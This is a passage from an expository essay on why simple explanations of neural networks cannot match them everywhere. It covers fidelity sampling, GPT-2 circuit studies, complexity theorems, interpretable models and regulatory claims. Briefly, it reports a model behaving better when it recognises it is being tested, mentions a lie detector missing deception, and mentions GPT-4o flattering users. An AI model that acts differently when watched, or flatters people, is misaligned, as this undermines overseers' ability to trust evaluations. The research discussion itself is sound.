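Where the disagreements fall matters because an explanation that is wrong about one common type of applicant may be useless, whereas errors on a million inputs that nobody ever submits may do no harm. The proofs so far establish a minimum number of disagreements but not their location. Researchers usually look for them by running the model and the explanation on a test sample, which works well for common inputs but badly for rare or new ones.

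### What a perfect test score allows

Suppose the analyst draws 3,000 applicants at random and the rule list matches the network on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of 3,000 matches is (1 − p)^3000, which is just under 5% when p is 0.1% and lower when p is higher. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If the bank's website answers 100 million queries, a rate just under 0.1% would still produce about 100,000 disagreements.

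If an analyst runs n tests and finds no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one disagreement in 100 million queries would take about 300 million tests, three times as many as there are queries.

If one applicant in 1,000 has income from abroad, a sample of 3,000 contains about three such applicants on average, and about one sample in twenty contains none. A rule list that is wrong about half of this group and right about everyone else has a 22% chance of a perfect score on a sample of that size. For the same reason, a surrogate can have high fidelity and still hide unfair treatment.

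These figures hold only if the analyst draws the sample from the people who will apply and finalizes the rule list before drawing it. If the analyst later corrects the list, they need a new sample. No sample gives information about inputs it could never contain, such as companies at a bank that has lent only to individuals.

When outputs are probabilities, disagreements also differ in size. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates how many tests it takes to limit how common large disagreements could be. With 1,049 random tests, for example, one can be 95% confident that at most 1% of inputs have a larger difference than the sixth largest in the sample, though the differences on those inputs can be far larger.

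They applied this kind of worst-case test to three published circuits. One covers how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to", where the right next word is "Mary". The difference between this circuit's probabilities and the model's (measured by KL divergence) averaged 5.15 over a million trials and reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, so parts of the model outside the circuit may matter mainly for romantic objects. The test was harsh, because the rest of the model received activations from an unrelated sentence. But a circuit for completing a range of years did fairly well on it. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's.

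### Disagreements on the model's mistakes

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four circuits for the same name task separately on prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and those it gets wrong. They replaced all activations outside each circuit with averages. The circuits gave the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. An algorithm had selected three of the circuits to match the model's output probabilities, including on its mistakes.

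This pattern is hard to see in an overall fidelity figure because the model chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. The fourth circuit, which researchers had found by hand, reproduced 99.5% of the right answers and 15.2% of the mistakes, so its overall fidelity was about 98.8%. Around 60% of its disagreements with the model fell on the 0.9% of prompts where the model was wrong. The explanation "it always chooses the right name" has a slightly higher fidelity, 99.1%, but reproduces none of the mistakes.

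Circuits may match fewer of a model's wrong answers partly because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small change can tip the answer. On a set of science questions, one circuit for Llama-3.1-8B matched 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its wrong ones. It matched only 46.7% of the right answers that were as close as the wrong ones. In the name task, however, the gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for close calls in the same way. One exception to the gap is a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, which reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its right answers.

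Zhang and colleagues recovered many of the missing mistakes by adding 63 outputs of attention heads at particular positions to the hand-found circuit. On new prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The extended circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original had missed. In 107 of these, the extended circuit switched to the right name when the added heads received information about a "snack" instead of the actual object. As with the kisses and necklaces, the object influenced the model's choice of name in a way that the original circuit left out.

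### Inputs unlike the training data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, compared small transformers with simplified versions of them on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the first task, the model reads a sequence of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep in training, and has to close them correctly. One attention layer finds the bracket to close by comparing vectors of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer in three ways:

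- They kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most on training data.
- They replaced each vector with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- They made the layer attend only to the position with the highest score.

With just four directions left, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on short sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On deeply nested sequences, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original did well. But restricting attention to a single position made the model slightly more accurate than the original on deep sequences. Depending on the simplification, an analyst could underestimate or overestimate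 the original's ability.

The result for new patterns is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs than it seems. According to the paper's appendix, almost every fresh sequence from the training distribution also has a new pattern, and the results on such sequences were nearly identical to those on long sequences with new patterns. An ordinary random test sample would therefore have exposed the disagreements that the test set of short sequences with familiar patterns missed.

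A second experiment avoids this problem. Friedman and colleagues trained models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals more often on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The difference was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head lowered the match on these predictions to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The match did not clearly differ between ordinary Java functions and more deeply nested ones, so not every change of inputs clearly lowers it. These comparisons cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Where it was wrong, the match was lower, both overall and for repeated names.

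*Faithful to What?*, a 2025 study, tested a linear surrogate for a network that predicts Californian house prices. It fitted both models to homes in the middle 80% of the income range. On homes in the lowest tenth, the surrogate's fidelity score was only 0.289, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger models and other kinds of explanation show similar failures.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They found that a language model uses different directions in its activations when it processes unfamiliar text, and that features learned from familiar text cover those directions less well. On prompts designed to induce false statements, replacing part of GPT-2 with a transcoder changed the cross-entropy by 0.047. After they realigned the transcoder's features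 with the new directions, the change was 0.001. The repair takes seconds but requires about 2,000 activations from the new kind of text, so someone has to know which kind of text to prepare for. It also helped much less on Llama-3.1-8B, where an autoencoder's effect on cross-entropy fell only from 0.065 to 0.060.

Looking inside a model can sometimes reveal how it will behave on new inputs when matching its outputs on familiar ones can't. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly but differ on new inputs. They could predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar inputs using only its attention patterns on familiar ones. Some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted, so a pattern can help predict what a model will do without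 correctly explaining how the model does it.

### Shifting weight to where the explanation fails

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, presents a theorem on how a change in the mix of inputs can separate two models that seemed equally good. It compares a "ground-truth model" f_W with a model f_E derived from an explanation. Each has a loss between 0 and B on every input, which measures how far its output is from the right answer. The theorem assumes that:

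1. On the training distribution P, the average losses of the two models differ by at most ε₀.
2. There is a region A in which the explanation's loss is higher than f_W's by at least δ on average.

If an input is drawn from A with probability λ and from P otherwise, the explanation's average loss exceeds f_W's by at least λδ − ε₀. This excess is at least δ on draws from A and at least −ε₀ on draws from P, so overall it is at least λδ − (1 − λ)ε₀ ≥ λδ − ε₀.

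For example, suppose f_W is wrong about 5% of applicants in every group. The explanation is also wrong about 5% of applicants in every group except recent immigrants, who are one applicant in 400. It is wrong about 45% of them, so δ is 0.4 and the overall difference ε₀ is 0.4/400 = 0.001. The bank then opens a branch that attracts many recent immigrants, and λ is 0.1. The theorem guarantees a difference of at least 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.001 = 0.039. The actual difference is 0.041, because the explanation's error rate rises from 5.1% to 9.1% while f_W's stays at 5%.

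Li calls such a shift modest. In this example, the shift changes the probability of any set of inputs by at most ten percentage points, but it makes recent immigrants about forty times as common.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support everything Li infers from it. In his summary, the shift leaves the ground-truth model unchanged, but the theorem guarantees only that f_W's average loss changes by at most λB, which is ten percentage points in the example. Since δ can't be greater than B, λB is never smaller than the guaranteed difference between the models. In the example, f_W is stable only because its error rate is the same in every group.

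Li also applies the theorem to every explanation that simplifies a model, on the grounds that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. But a disagreement with the model doesn't guarantee that a region like A exists. When GPT-2 outputs the wrong name and the circuit meant to explain it outputs the right one, the circuit has the lower loss. The inputs where they disagree may also have zero probability under P, in which case no reweighting of P can give them positive probability.

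Treating the model's own output as the right answer closes most of this gap. The model's loss is then zero under any distribution, and the explanation's average loss is its rate of disagreement with the model, e. If e is above zero, A can be the set of all inputs on which the two disagree, and the disagreement rate in the new mix is (1 − λ)e + λ. The theorem then applies to any explanation that sometimes disagrees with the model in practice, but it shows little more than that an explanation fails more often when the inputs it fails on become more common.

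Li recommends combining many explanations instead of relying on one. That may reduce errors, but a combination that makes predictions is itself a single explanation, so the theorem applies to it too.

### Proving that there are no disagreements

A proof that two models agree would have to cover every input, and forty yes-or-no facts already give 1.1 trillion possible inputs. Some kinds of model can be compared much faster than by checking each input. With two decision trees, one can take every pair of leaves, one from each tree, and check whether they give different answers and whether any applicant could reach both. Two trees with 500 leaves each have only 250,000 pairs.

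No such shortcut is known for neural networks, and even a tiny network shows why. Give each yes-or-no fact a whole-number weight, and let s be the sum of the weights of the facts that are "yes". If h is half the sum of all the weights, three ReLU units can compute

ReLU(s − h + 1) − 2 × ReLU(s − h) + ReLU(s − h − 1).

When h is a whole number, this is 1 if s equals h, and 0 for any other possible s. With weights of 4, 5, 7, 10 and 12, h is 19. Both 7 + 12 and 4 + 5 + 10 equal 19, so the explanation "it always returns 0" is wrong on two of the 32 inputs. If the last weight is 14 instead of 12, h is 20. No selection of weights adds up to 20, so the explanation is correct on all 32 inputs.

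Checking the explanation therefore means finding out whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) uses it to prove that it is also NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer always returns 0.

How hard it is to decide whether two ReLU networks compute the same function depends on which inputs are allowed. If the inputs can be any real numbers, there is a fast method for networks with one hidden layer. But *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers that is two or more. A single input can show that two networks differ, and anyone can check it by running both, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof that works whenever two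 networks are the same. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving agreement to within a fixed error is also coNP-complete.

These results concern the hardest cases. Software can sometimes prove that an explanation agrees with its model on part of the input space. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image models and prove that each circuit agrees with its model throughout a continuous region of inputs. If an explanation is shorter than K(f), the length of the shortest exact description of the model, no such proof can cover every input, because the explanation and the model must differ somewhere.

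## What can an explanation still do if it cannot match the model everywhere?

If a bank's network has no short exact explanation, the bank can replace the network with a model that people can read, or use simple rules instead for some applicants. It can also keep the network and accept explanations that are sometimes wrong or that describe only one aspect of its behaviour.

### Replacing the network

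In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people who make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant parole, should train an interpretable model from the start, for example a short rule list. Her reason is that an explanation that agreed with the original model everywhere would make that model unnecessary, while any other explanation misdescribes the model's decisions about some people. With an interpretable model, the Complexity Gap Theorem no longer implies any disagreement, because the model is its own explanation and the complexity gap is zero.

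We may still need a model even when we have an exact explanation of it. AlphaZero's training recipe may be a short, exact explanation of the network, but nobody would repeat the training to choose a move. Rudin's argument works for explanations that a person can apply quickly. For example, a bank with an exact 12-leaf tree for its random forest might as well use the tree.

Rudin also points out that an explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong 10% of the time, so an applicant can't rely on it without knowing which cases are wrong. She adds that we then can't trust the model either, but this doesn't follow, because the bank can measure the network's accuracy on past loans without explaining anything.

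Rudin's criticism of what fidelity measures is stronger. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an explanation based on race can reproduce most of the predictions of a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks this misled the news organisation ProPublica when it studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict rearrest. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that the score depended on race. A completely faithful explanation couldn't mislead people in this way, because if changing only a person's race never changes the model's output, it can't change the explanation's output either.

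#### Do readable models predict as well?

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

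The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its rates of false positives and false negatives are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts. If clerks enter 1% of those facts wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.

But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself says it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. A short list that matches this secret formula may not match a neural network. Her broader claim does cover neural networks. She says that they and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or decision lists when the data are tables of meaningful facts. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.

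CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every list could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS can rule out most of them without trying them, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

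Others expect readable models to do worse. Wang and Lin, in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, say that some loss of accuracy is often inevitable, especially if users have high standards for interpretability. *Not being able to say why you see a 2* (2021) generally sides with Rudin but accepts that simple models have not yet caught up in some applications. The gap is clearest for images. Frosst and Hinton's soft decision trees classified handwritten digits less accurately than a neural network, even when they learned from its predictions. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images and suggests making such models partly interpretable. Even then, there may be no short, exact description of the whole model.

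*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) observes that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and transparency isn't a quantitative measure. Rudin proposes a rule that would produce measurements by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task.

### Letting rules overrule the network

A bank can use different models for different applicants. In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) put a short rule list in front of the network. Applicants who match a rule get that rule's decision, with the rules as the explanation. The rest get the network's decision and no explanation. The share of applicants who match a rule is the list's *coverage*.

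In the eight-row loan table from the first section, the bank could use two rules:

1. Refuse anyone with a recent default.
2. Approve anyone with no recent default and light debts.

These rules cover 86% of applicants and change only one kind of decision. The network approved the 1% of applicants who have a recent default, heavy debts and a long time in the job, and the bank now refuses them. The rule about defaults was wrong about this group as a post-hoc explanation, but it is now right because the bank follows it. The method gets around the theorem by changing the model wherever a rule disagrees with it and by predicting nothing for the remaining 14%. Whether the change improves the bank's decisions depends on whether the people it now refuses would have repaid.

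Ribeiro (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, had already proposed explaining models with rules that make clear when they apply. But those rules leave the model unchanged and hold only with high probability. Frost and colleagues describe someone who is refused a loan because their salary is 15,000, then learns that someone earning 10,000 got one.

In one mammogram classifier, three rules about the shape and edges of a growth decide 63% of test cases, and a neural network decides the rest. The combined system is right 79% of the time, within one percentage point of the network's accuracy on its own.

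The algorithm builds the list one rule at a time. From the rules that match enough of the remaining training cases, it picks the one with the lowest share of mistakes. Suppose that there is a good list of k rules with coverage c and a mistake rate of b. Frost and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a list with at most 4k rules, coverage of at least c/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4b. The limit on mistakes works as follows:

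1. Until the algorithm reaches a coverage of c/2, more than half of the cases that the good list covers are still available.
2. Ignore any rule in the good list with fewer than c/(4k) of all cases left. There are at most k such rules, so together they account for less than c/4.
3. The other rules in the good list therefore still cover more than c/4, and they make mistakes on at most b × c.
4. At least one of them must have a mistake rate below bc ÷ (c/4) = 4b (or equal to zero if b is zero). The algorithm picks a rule that is at least as good.

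If the good list has five rules, 60% coverage and 5% mistakes, the theorem guarantees only a list of up to 20 rules with at least 30% coverage and at most 20% mistakes. Each of those rules can combine up to five of the original conditions, so the list could contain as many as 100. The mammogram list is far shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee such a short list.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) does the same with trees. Its simplest method grows an ordinary tree, then uses the black box in each leaf where the black box's error rate plus a penalty λ is lower than the tree's error rate. For example, if λ is 5% and the black box is wrong 5% of the time everywhere, the method uses the black box in leaves where the tree is wrong more than 10% of the time. Two more elaborate methods, which take the black box into account while building the tree,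 did about equally well on real data.

Their results are also recent evidence on Rudin's claim. With the method that searches for the best tree, average accuracy over 15 data sets fell from 86.1% when the tree had to decide at least a quarter of cases to 84.1% when it had to decide at least three quarters. Better trees might lose less accuracy, because these could split numbers only at the median. The average leaves out three artificial problems that resemble parity, on which trees built one split at a time are known to fail.

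A tree that used 112 human-readable concepts to identify 200 bird species in photographs classified 57% of them and left the rest to an image network. The combination was as accurate as a standard model that passes the concepts through a small network of about 60,000 weights. But a neural network also has to recognise the concepts in the photograph, and the tree doesn't explain that step.

Deferral leaves some people with no explanation, and they may be the ones who most want one. In the loan example, these people all have heavy debts and no recent default, but the network approves some and refuses others. Frost and colleagues accept that their method is unsuitable where regulators require an explanation for everyone.

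### Explaining the largest networks

No short rule list could take over a large part of what a chatbot does. In the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, can explain such models either. They say the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes (a terabyte is a billion kilobytes), while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, it should be possible to make the model orders of magnitude more efficient.

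This argument is close to an informal version of the Complexity Gap Theorem, but it measures complexity by file size, which can be much larger than K(f). It also assumes that a short explanation would give an efficient model, which is false for Go, where a short program can find the best move but would take far too long to run. The conclusion is still plausible for language models, because they reproduce so many facts that no known short program can derive.

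Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a compressed explanation keeps the general pattern and loses the unusual cases, where risks often arise. The circuit that researchers found by hand for choosing names in GPT-2 small supports this argument, since it failed to capture most of the model's mistakes.

They also cite the field's record of explanations that failed further tests. Some maps that highlight the important parts of an image barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different data set. After months of work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, a team found a group of components that seemed to perform one task, but the components performed worse when the question format changed slightly.

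Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. But a description of such a pattern is far shorter than the model, so the argument about length counts equally against treating it as a full explanation. They defend the approach as a practical way to change what models do.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. The hash function SHA-256 is also closed, deterministic and built by people, yet nobody can predict its output without running it. Access to every part of a system doesn't guarantee that a useful short description of it exists. Potts accepts that current methods may fail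 but wants researchers to look for better ones. He also concedes that he can't point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. When a version of GPT-4o flattered its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour and corrected it through training and changes to its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of its internal workings.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. This view fits the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, where a simple procedure accounts for nearly all the behaviour. It is less helpful for a model that has memorised a million birth dates, because the explanation would have to include the dates.

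#### Partial findings that are useful

Other researchers accept that their explanations will be incomplete and ask whether the explanations help with a particular task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces that Google DeepMind's team has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The team used to judge sparse autoencoders by how closely they reconstructed a model's activations, but couldn't say what a smaller, nonzero error meant or how small the error had to be. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends choosing tasks with measurable results that relate to a safety goal.

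His main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of bad behaviour in tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction during the tests, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. They understood very little about how the model worked, but they learned that the original result was unreliable.

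The subtraction did not reveal the true rate of bad behaviour, because it removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested and might have caused some of the bad behaviour itself. The DeepMind team says that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty, and warns that success on a test task can be misleading. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it is about to lie could get a perfect score and still miss real deception.

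Because of their quadrilemma, Suzuki and Wang similarly recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Their theorem doesn't show which parts matter, though, and a surprising failure may come from a part that nobody thought important.

An explanation that sometimes disagrees with the model can still suggest a hypothesis about nature, which scientists then have to test against theory or by experiment. A completely faithful explanation would be less valuable to them than it sounds, because its hypotheses would need the same tests. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model describes how the model makes its predictions. Nature may produce the same outcomes in another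 way.

### Exact statements about one property

An explanation can be short and true for every input if it doesn't predict every output. Suppose a model decides who gets a loan from forty yes-or-no facts, one of which is whether the applicant is a woman. For each combination of the other 39 facts, somebody tosses a coin once and uses the result for both men and women. This takes about 550 billion tosses, so K(f) is almost certainly around 550 billion bits. Yet the statement "changing the applicant's sex never changes the decision" is exactly true. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because it isn't enough to predict whether an applicant gets a loan.

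Limits on the output can be just as simple. If a network suggests the size of each loan and the last line of code replaces any amount above 50,000 with 50,000, the bank can promise never to lend more than that. It can prove this from the last line alone, however complicated the network is.

A short elementary argument shows how much such a statement leaves open. One way to describe f exactly is to state the property, list all the functions that have it in a fixed order, and give f's position in the list. If M functions have the property, then

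K(f) ≤ length of the property + log₂ M + overhead,

where the length is that of a program that checks whether a function has the property. In the example of the coin tosses, M is 2^(550 billion). The statement about men and women rules out all but a tiny fraction of the possible functions of forty facts, but it still leaves about 550 billion bits unspecified. Whenever K(f) is large, a short true statement about f must also be true of an enormous number of other functions. People who explain a model this way have changed the question from what it will do to whether there is something it never does.

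People using a simple explanation also have to know which question to ask. Training may produce a network that treats men and women alike in almost every case, with a few exceptions that make it false to say it always does. *The limited upside of interpretability* makes the related point that coarse models for predicting the behaviour of advanced AI have a realistic chance of holding up in new situations, but only for a limited range of predictions.

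It is also hard to prove that a network has a property its designers didn't build in. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that supported the work on compact proofs, doubts that such proofs will ever work for large networks. The reason, according to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. It is especially hard to prove facts that seem to be true only because no pattern makes them false. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

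### Scoring an explanation by the surprise it leaves

ARC wants to replace proofs with *heuristic explanations*, which give a best guess by treating things as unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a connection. For example, the best guess is that one in ten digits of π is zero, and anyone who finds a new pattern can revise it. ARC compares the program that would weigh such arguments to a proof checker, but the program would estimate a quantity instead of accepting or rejecting a proof. For the network that picks the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to its true accuracy than the limits that Gross and colleagues had proved.

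ARC compares heuristic explanations by adding two numbers, both in bits. One is how surprising the explanation is, or roughly how many coincidences it needs. The other is how surprising the behaviour still is once the explanation is known. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit returns TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

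| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The entries come from the following steps:

1. With no explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE. That makes one bit of surprise per input, or 256 in total.
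2. The final gate could have been an AND, so noticing that it is an OR costs one bit. An OR gate returns TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, which leaves log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits per input.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern across 15 pairs of positions, at one bit per pair. The halves therefore tend to give opposite results, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125% and leaves 0.356 bits per input.
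4. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs. The bottom half is therefore the exact opposite of the top half, one of them is always TRUE, and no surprise remains.

"It always returns TRUE" is a completely faithful explanation of this circuit in the sense used so far, and it takes far fewer than 256 bits. ARC wouldn't accept it because it only restates the behaviour. ARC wants to know why these particular gates always give TRUE, which is a different question from the one the Complexity Gap Theorem answers.

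A closely related sum, which statisticians call *minimum description length*, does apply to explanations that predict outputs. Suppose the bank's analyst has three rule lists for the network's decisions on 10,000 past applications. Without a list, recording the decisions takes 10,000 bits. With one, the analyst records only the list's errors, which takes about 10,000 × H(δ) bits, where δ is the list's error rate and H is the binary entropy from earlier.

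| Length of the list (bits) | Fidelity | Bits to correct the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 3,274 | 3,774 |
| 2,000 | 98% | 1,414 | 3,414 |
| 4,000 | 99.5% | 454 | 4,454 |

The list of 2,000 bits has the lowest total, although the longest list is more accurate. With this method, a simple explanation can make errors, and the bits needed to correct them count towards its total. The list and its corrections together reproduce all 10,000 decisions, so apart from a small overhead, the total can't be less than the length of the shortest program that reproduces them. ARC makes a similar allowance for networks that memorise facts. It considers a lookup table good enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

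The weak point of surprise accounting is deciding what to count as a surprise. Counting one bit of surprise for the final OR gate assumes that an AND gate was equally likely. That is reasonable in the example because the author chose the gates of the top half at random and built the bottom half as its opposite. For a trained network, it is much less clear which patterns to expect before training. ARC proposes searching for explanations while the network trains, so that the search can account for how training shaped the network.

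ARC is still developing these methods. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC currently aims to estimate properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on random samples would. Doing better than sampling would be most useful for rare events, which random samples easily miss. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that the plan to find such explanations and use them to detect misaligned systems is an ambitious bet.

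## Do these results make legal demands for explanations impossible to meet?

Rao, Suzuki and Wang, and Günther and colleagues all draw conclusions for lawmakers from their theorems. Rao makes the strongest claim, that some current rules implicitly require something mathematically impossible. To check this, we need to know what his theorem proves and what the rules require.

### Rao's regulatory impossibility theorem

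According to Rao's Theorem 4.6, no regulatory framework can "simultaneously pursue" unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Anyone can pursue all three, so he must mean that no framework can guarantee them, which is how he puts it later. His proof goes like this:

1. Let k_human be the complexity of the most complex explanation a person can understand, and let δ_negligible be the largest error that counts as negligible.
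2. If capabilities are unrestricted, K(f) can be as large as you like.
3. Once K(f) exceeds k_human by more than a constant, every explanation a person can understand has some error.
4. By his Theorem 2.18, that error is at least the smallest distance between a correct output and an incorrect one.
5. For sufficiently complex models, this distance is greater than δ_negligible.

The first four steps are correct for worst-case error, but Rao gives no argument for the fifth. The distance in step 4 depends on which outputs are possible, not on K(f). If a model returns scores to three decimal places, the distance is 0.001 whether the complexity gap is ten bits or ten billion bits.

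Step 5 fails for some models that are easy to construct. Suppose a model takes forty yes-or-no facts and returns a score of either 0.500 or 0.501, fixed in advance by a coin toss for each combination of facts. K(f) is almost certainly about 1.1 trillion bits, yet the explanation "it always returns 0.5" is never off by more than 0.001. Adding more facts increases K(f) without limit but leaves the maximum error the same.

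For yes-or-no decisions, the distance is 1, so step 5 is true, but the explanation might be wrong about only one applicant in a trillion.

Rao's own proof of Theorem 3.18, which states that explanation error grows with the model's complexity, contradicts step 5. In it, he says the same distance shrinks as models become more complex, in proportion to C(f)^(−γ), where C(f) is a practical measure of complexity and γ is positive. A few lines later he uses C(f)^γ instead, without explaining the change of sign.

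We can prove a weaker version of Theorem 4.6 with the hidden-parity model from earlier. Suppose people can understand at most one page, or 21,000 bits. Take a model that returns the parity of a secret subset of 21,050 yes-or-no facts. For nearly every subset, every one-page explanation is wrong on at least 49% of inputs. So a framework that permits every possible model can't guarantee that each has a readable explanation with a small error.

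We can infer little from this about the systems that regulators deal with. K(f) doesn't measure capability, since a hidden parity with a large K(f) is useless to a bank, and a short program can play perfect Go if it has enough time. The repaired theorem also leaves open whether a particular credit model or chatbot has a short explanation that is nearly always right.

*The Explainability Trilemma*, an article in the AI assurance newsletter The Burden of Proof, nevertheless presents Rao's result as proven and says that readers can have any two of the three properties but not all three. It applies this claim to the EU AI Act, British defence guidance and international guidance on medical devices. But it also describes a classifier of retinal scans whose simple explanation is right on every scan a clinic could encounter and wrong only on physically impossible ones. In use, that classifier would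 have all three properties.

### Other advice to lawmakers

Rao also points out that a rule is infeasible if it demands an explanation shorter than the shortest one with the permitted error. This is true by definition. He recommends that regulators assess feasibility before they apply a rule, but if length means program length, they can usually only confirm that a rule is feasible, by finding an explanation that meets both the length and error limits. Failing to find one proves little, because there is no general method for showing that no short program meets the error limit.

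His Theorem 4.8 states that the best framework sets lower error limits for riskier uses. In the proof, he assumes that riskier uses need stricter limits, then sets each limit to the smallest error that an explanation can achieve within the complexity limit for that risk tier. If people can understand equally complex explanations in every tier, this formula gives a model the same error limit in all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that limits should be stricter for parole than for film recommendations, though that may be good policy.

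Suzuki and Wang conclude from their quadrilemma that governance should be based on the assumption that explanations of AI are never completely faithful. This is safer advice than Rao's because it doesn't claim that the error must be large. But it doesn't help lawmakers decide how much error to allow, since the theorem covers only complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to future work.

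A legal demand for a completely faithful explanation isn't always impossible to meet, however. Suzuki and Wang accept that complete faithfulness may be achievable where a simpler, less accurate surrogate is good enough. Suppose a law required every bank to publish a one-page explanation that predicts all its lending decisions. A bank whose network had a K(f) of a billion bits couldn't comply while using that network, but it could comply by replacing the network with the analyst's five rules. The theorems take the model as given, but a company can choose another one. A demand for complete faithfulness would therefore work as a ban on complex models, which companies could obey, though it might do more harm than good.

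### What the AI Act requires

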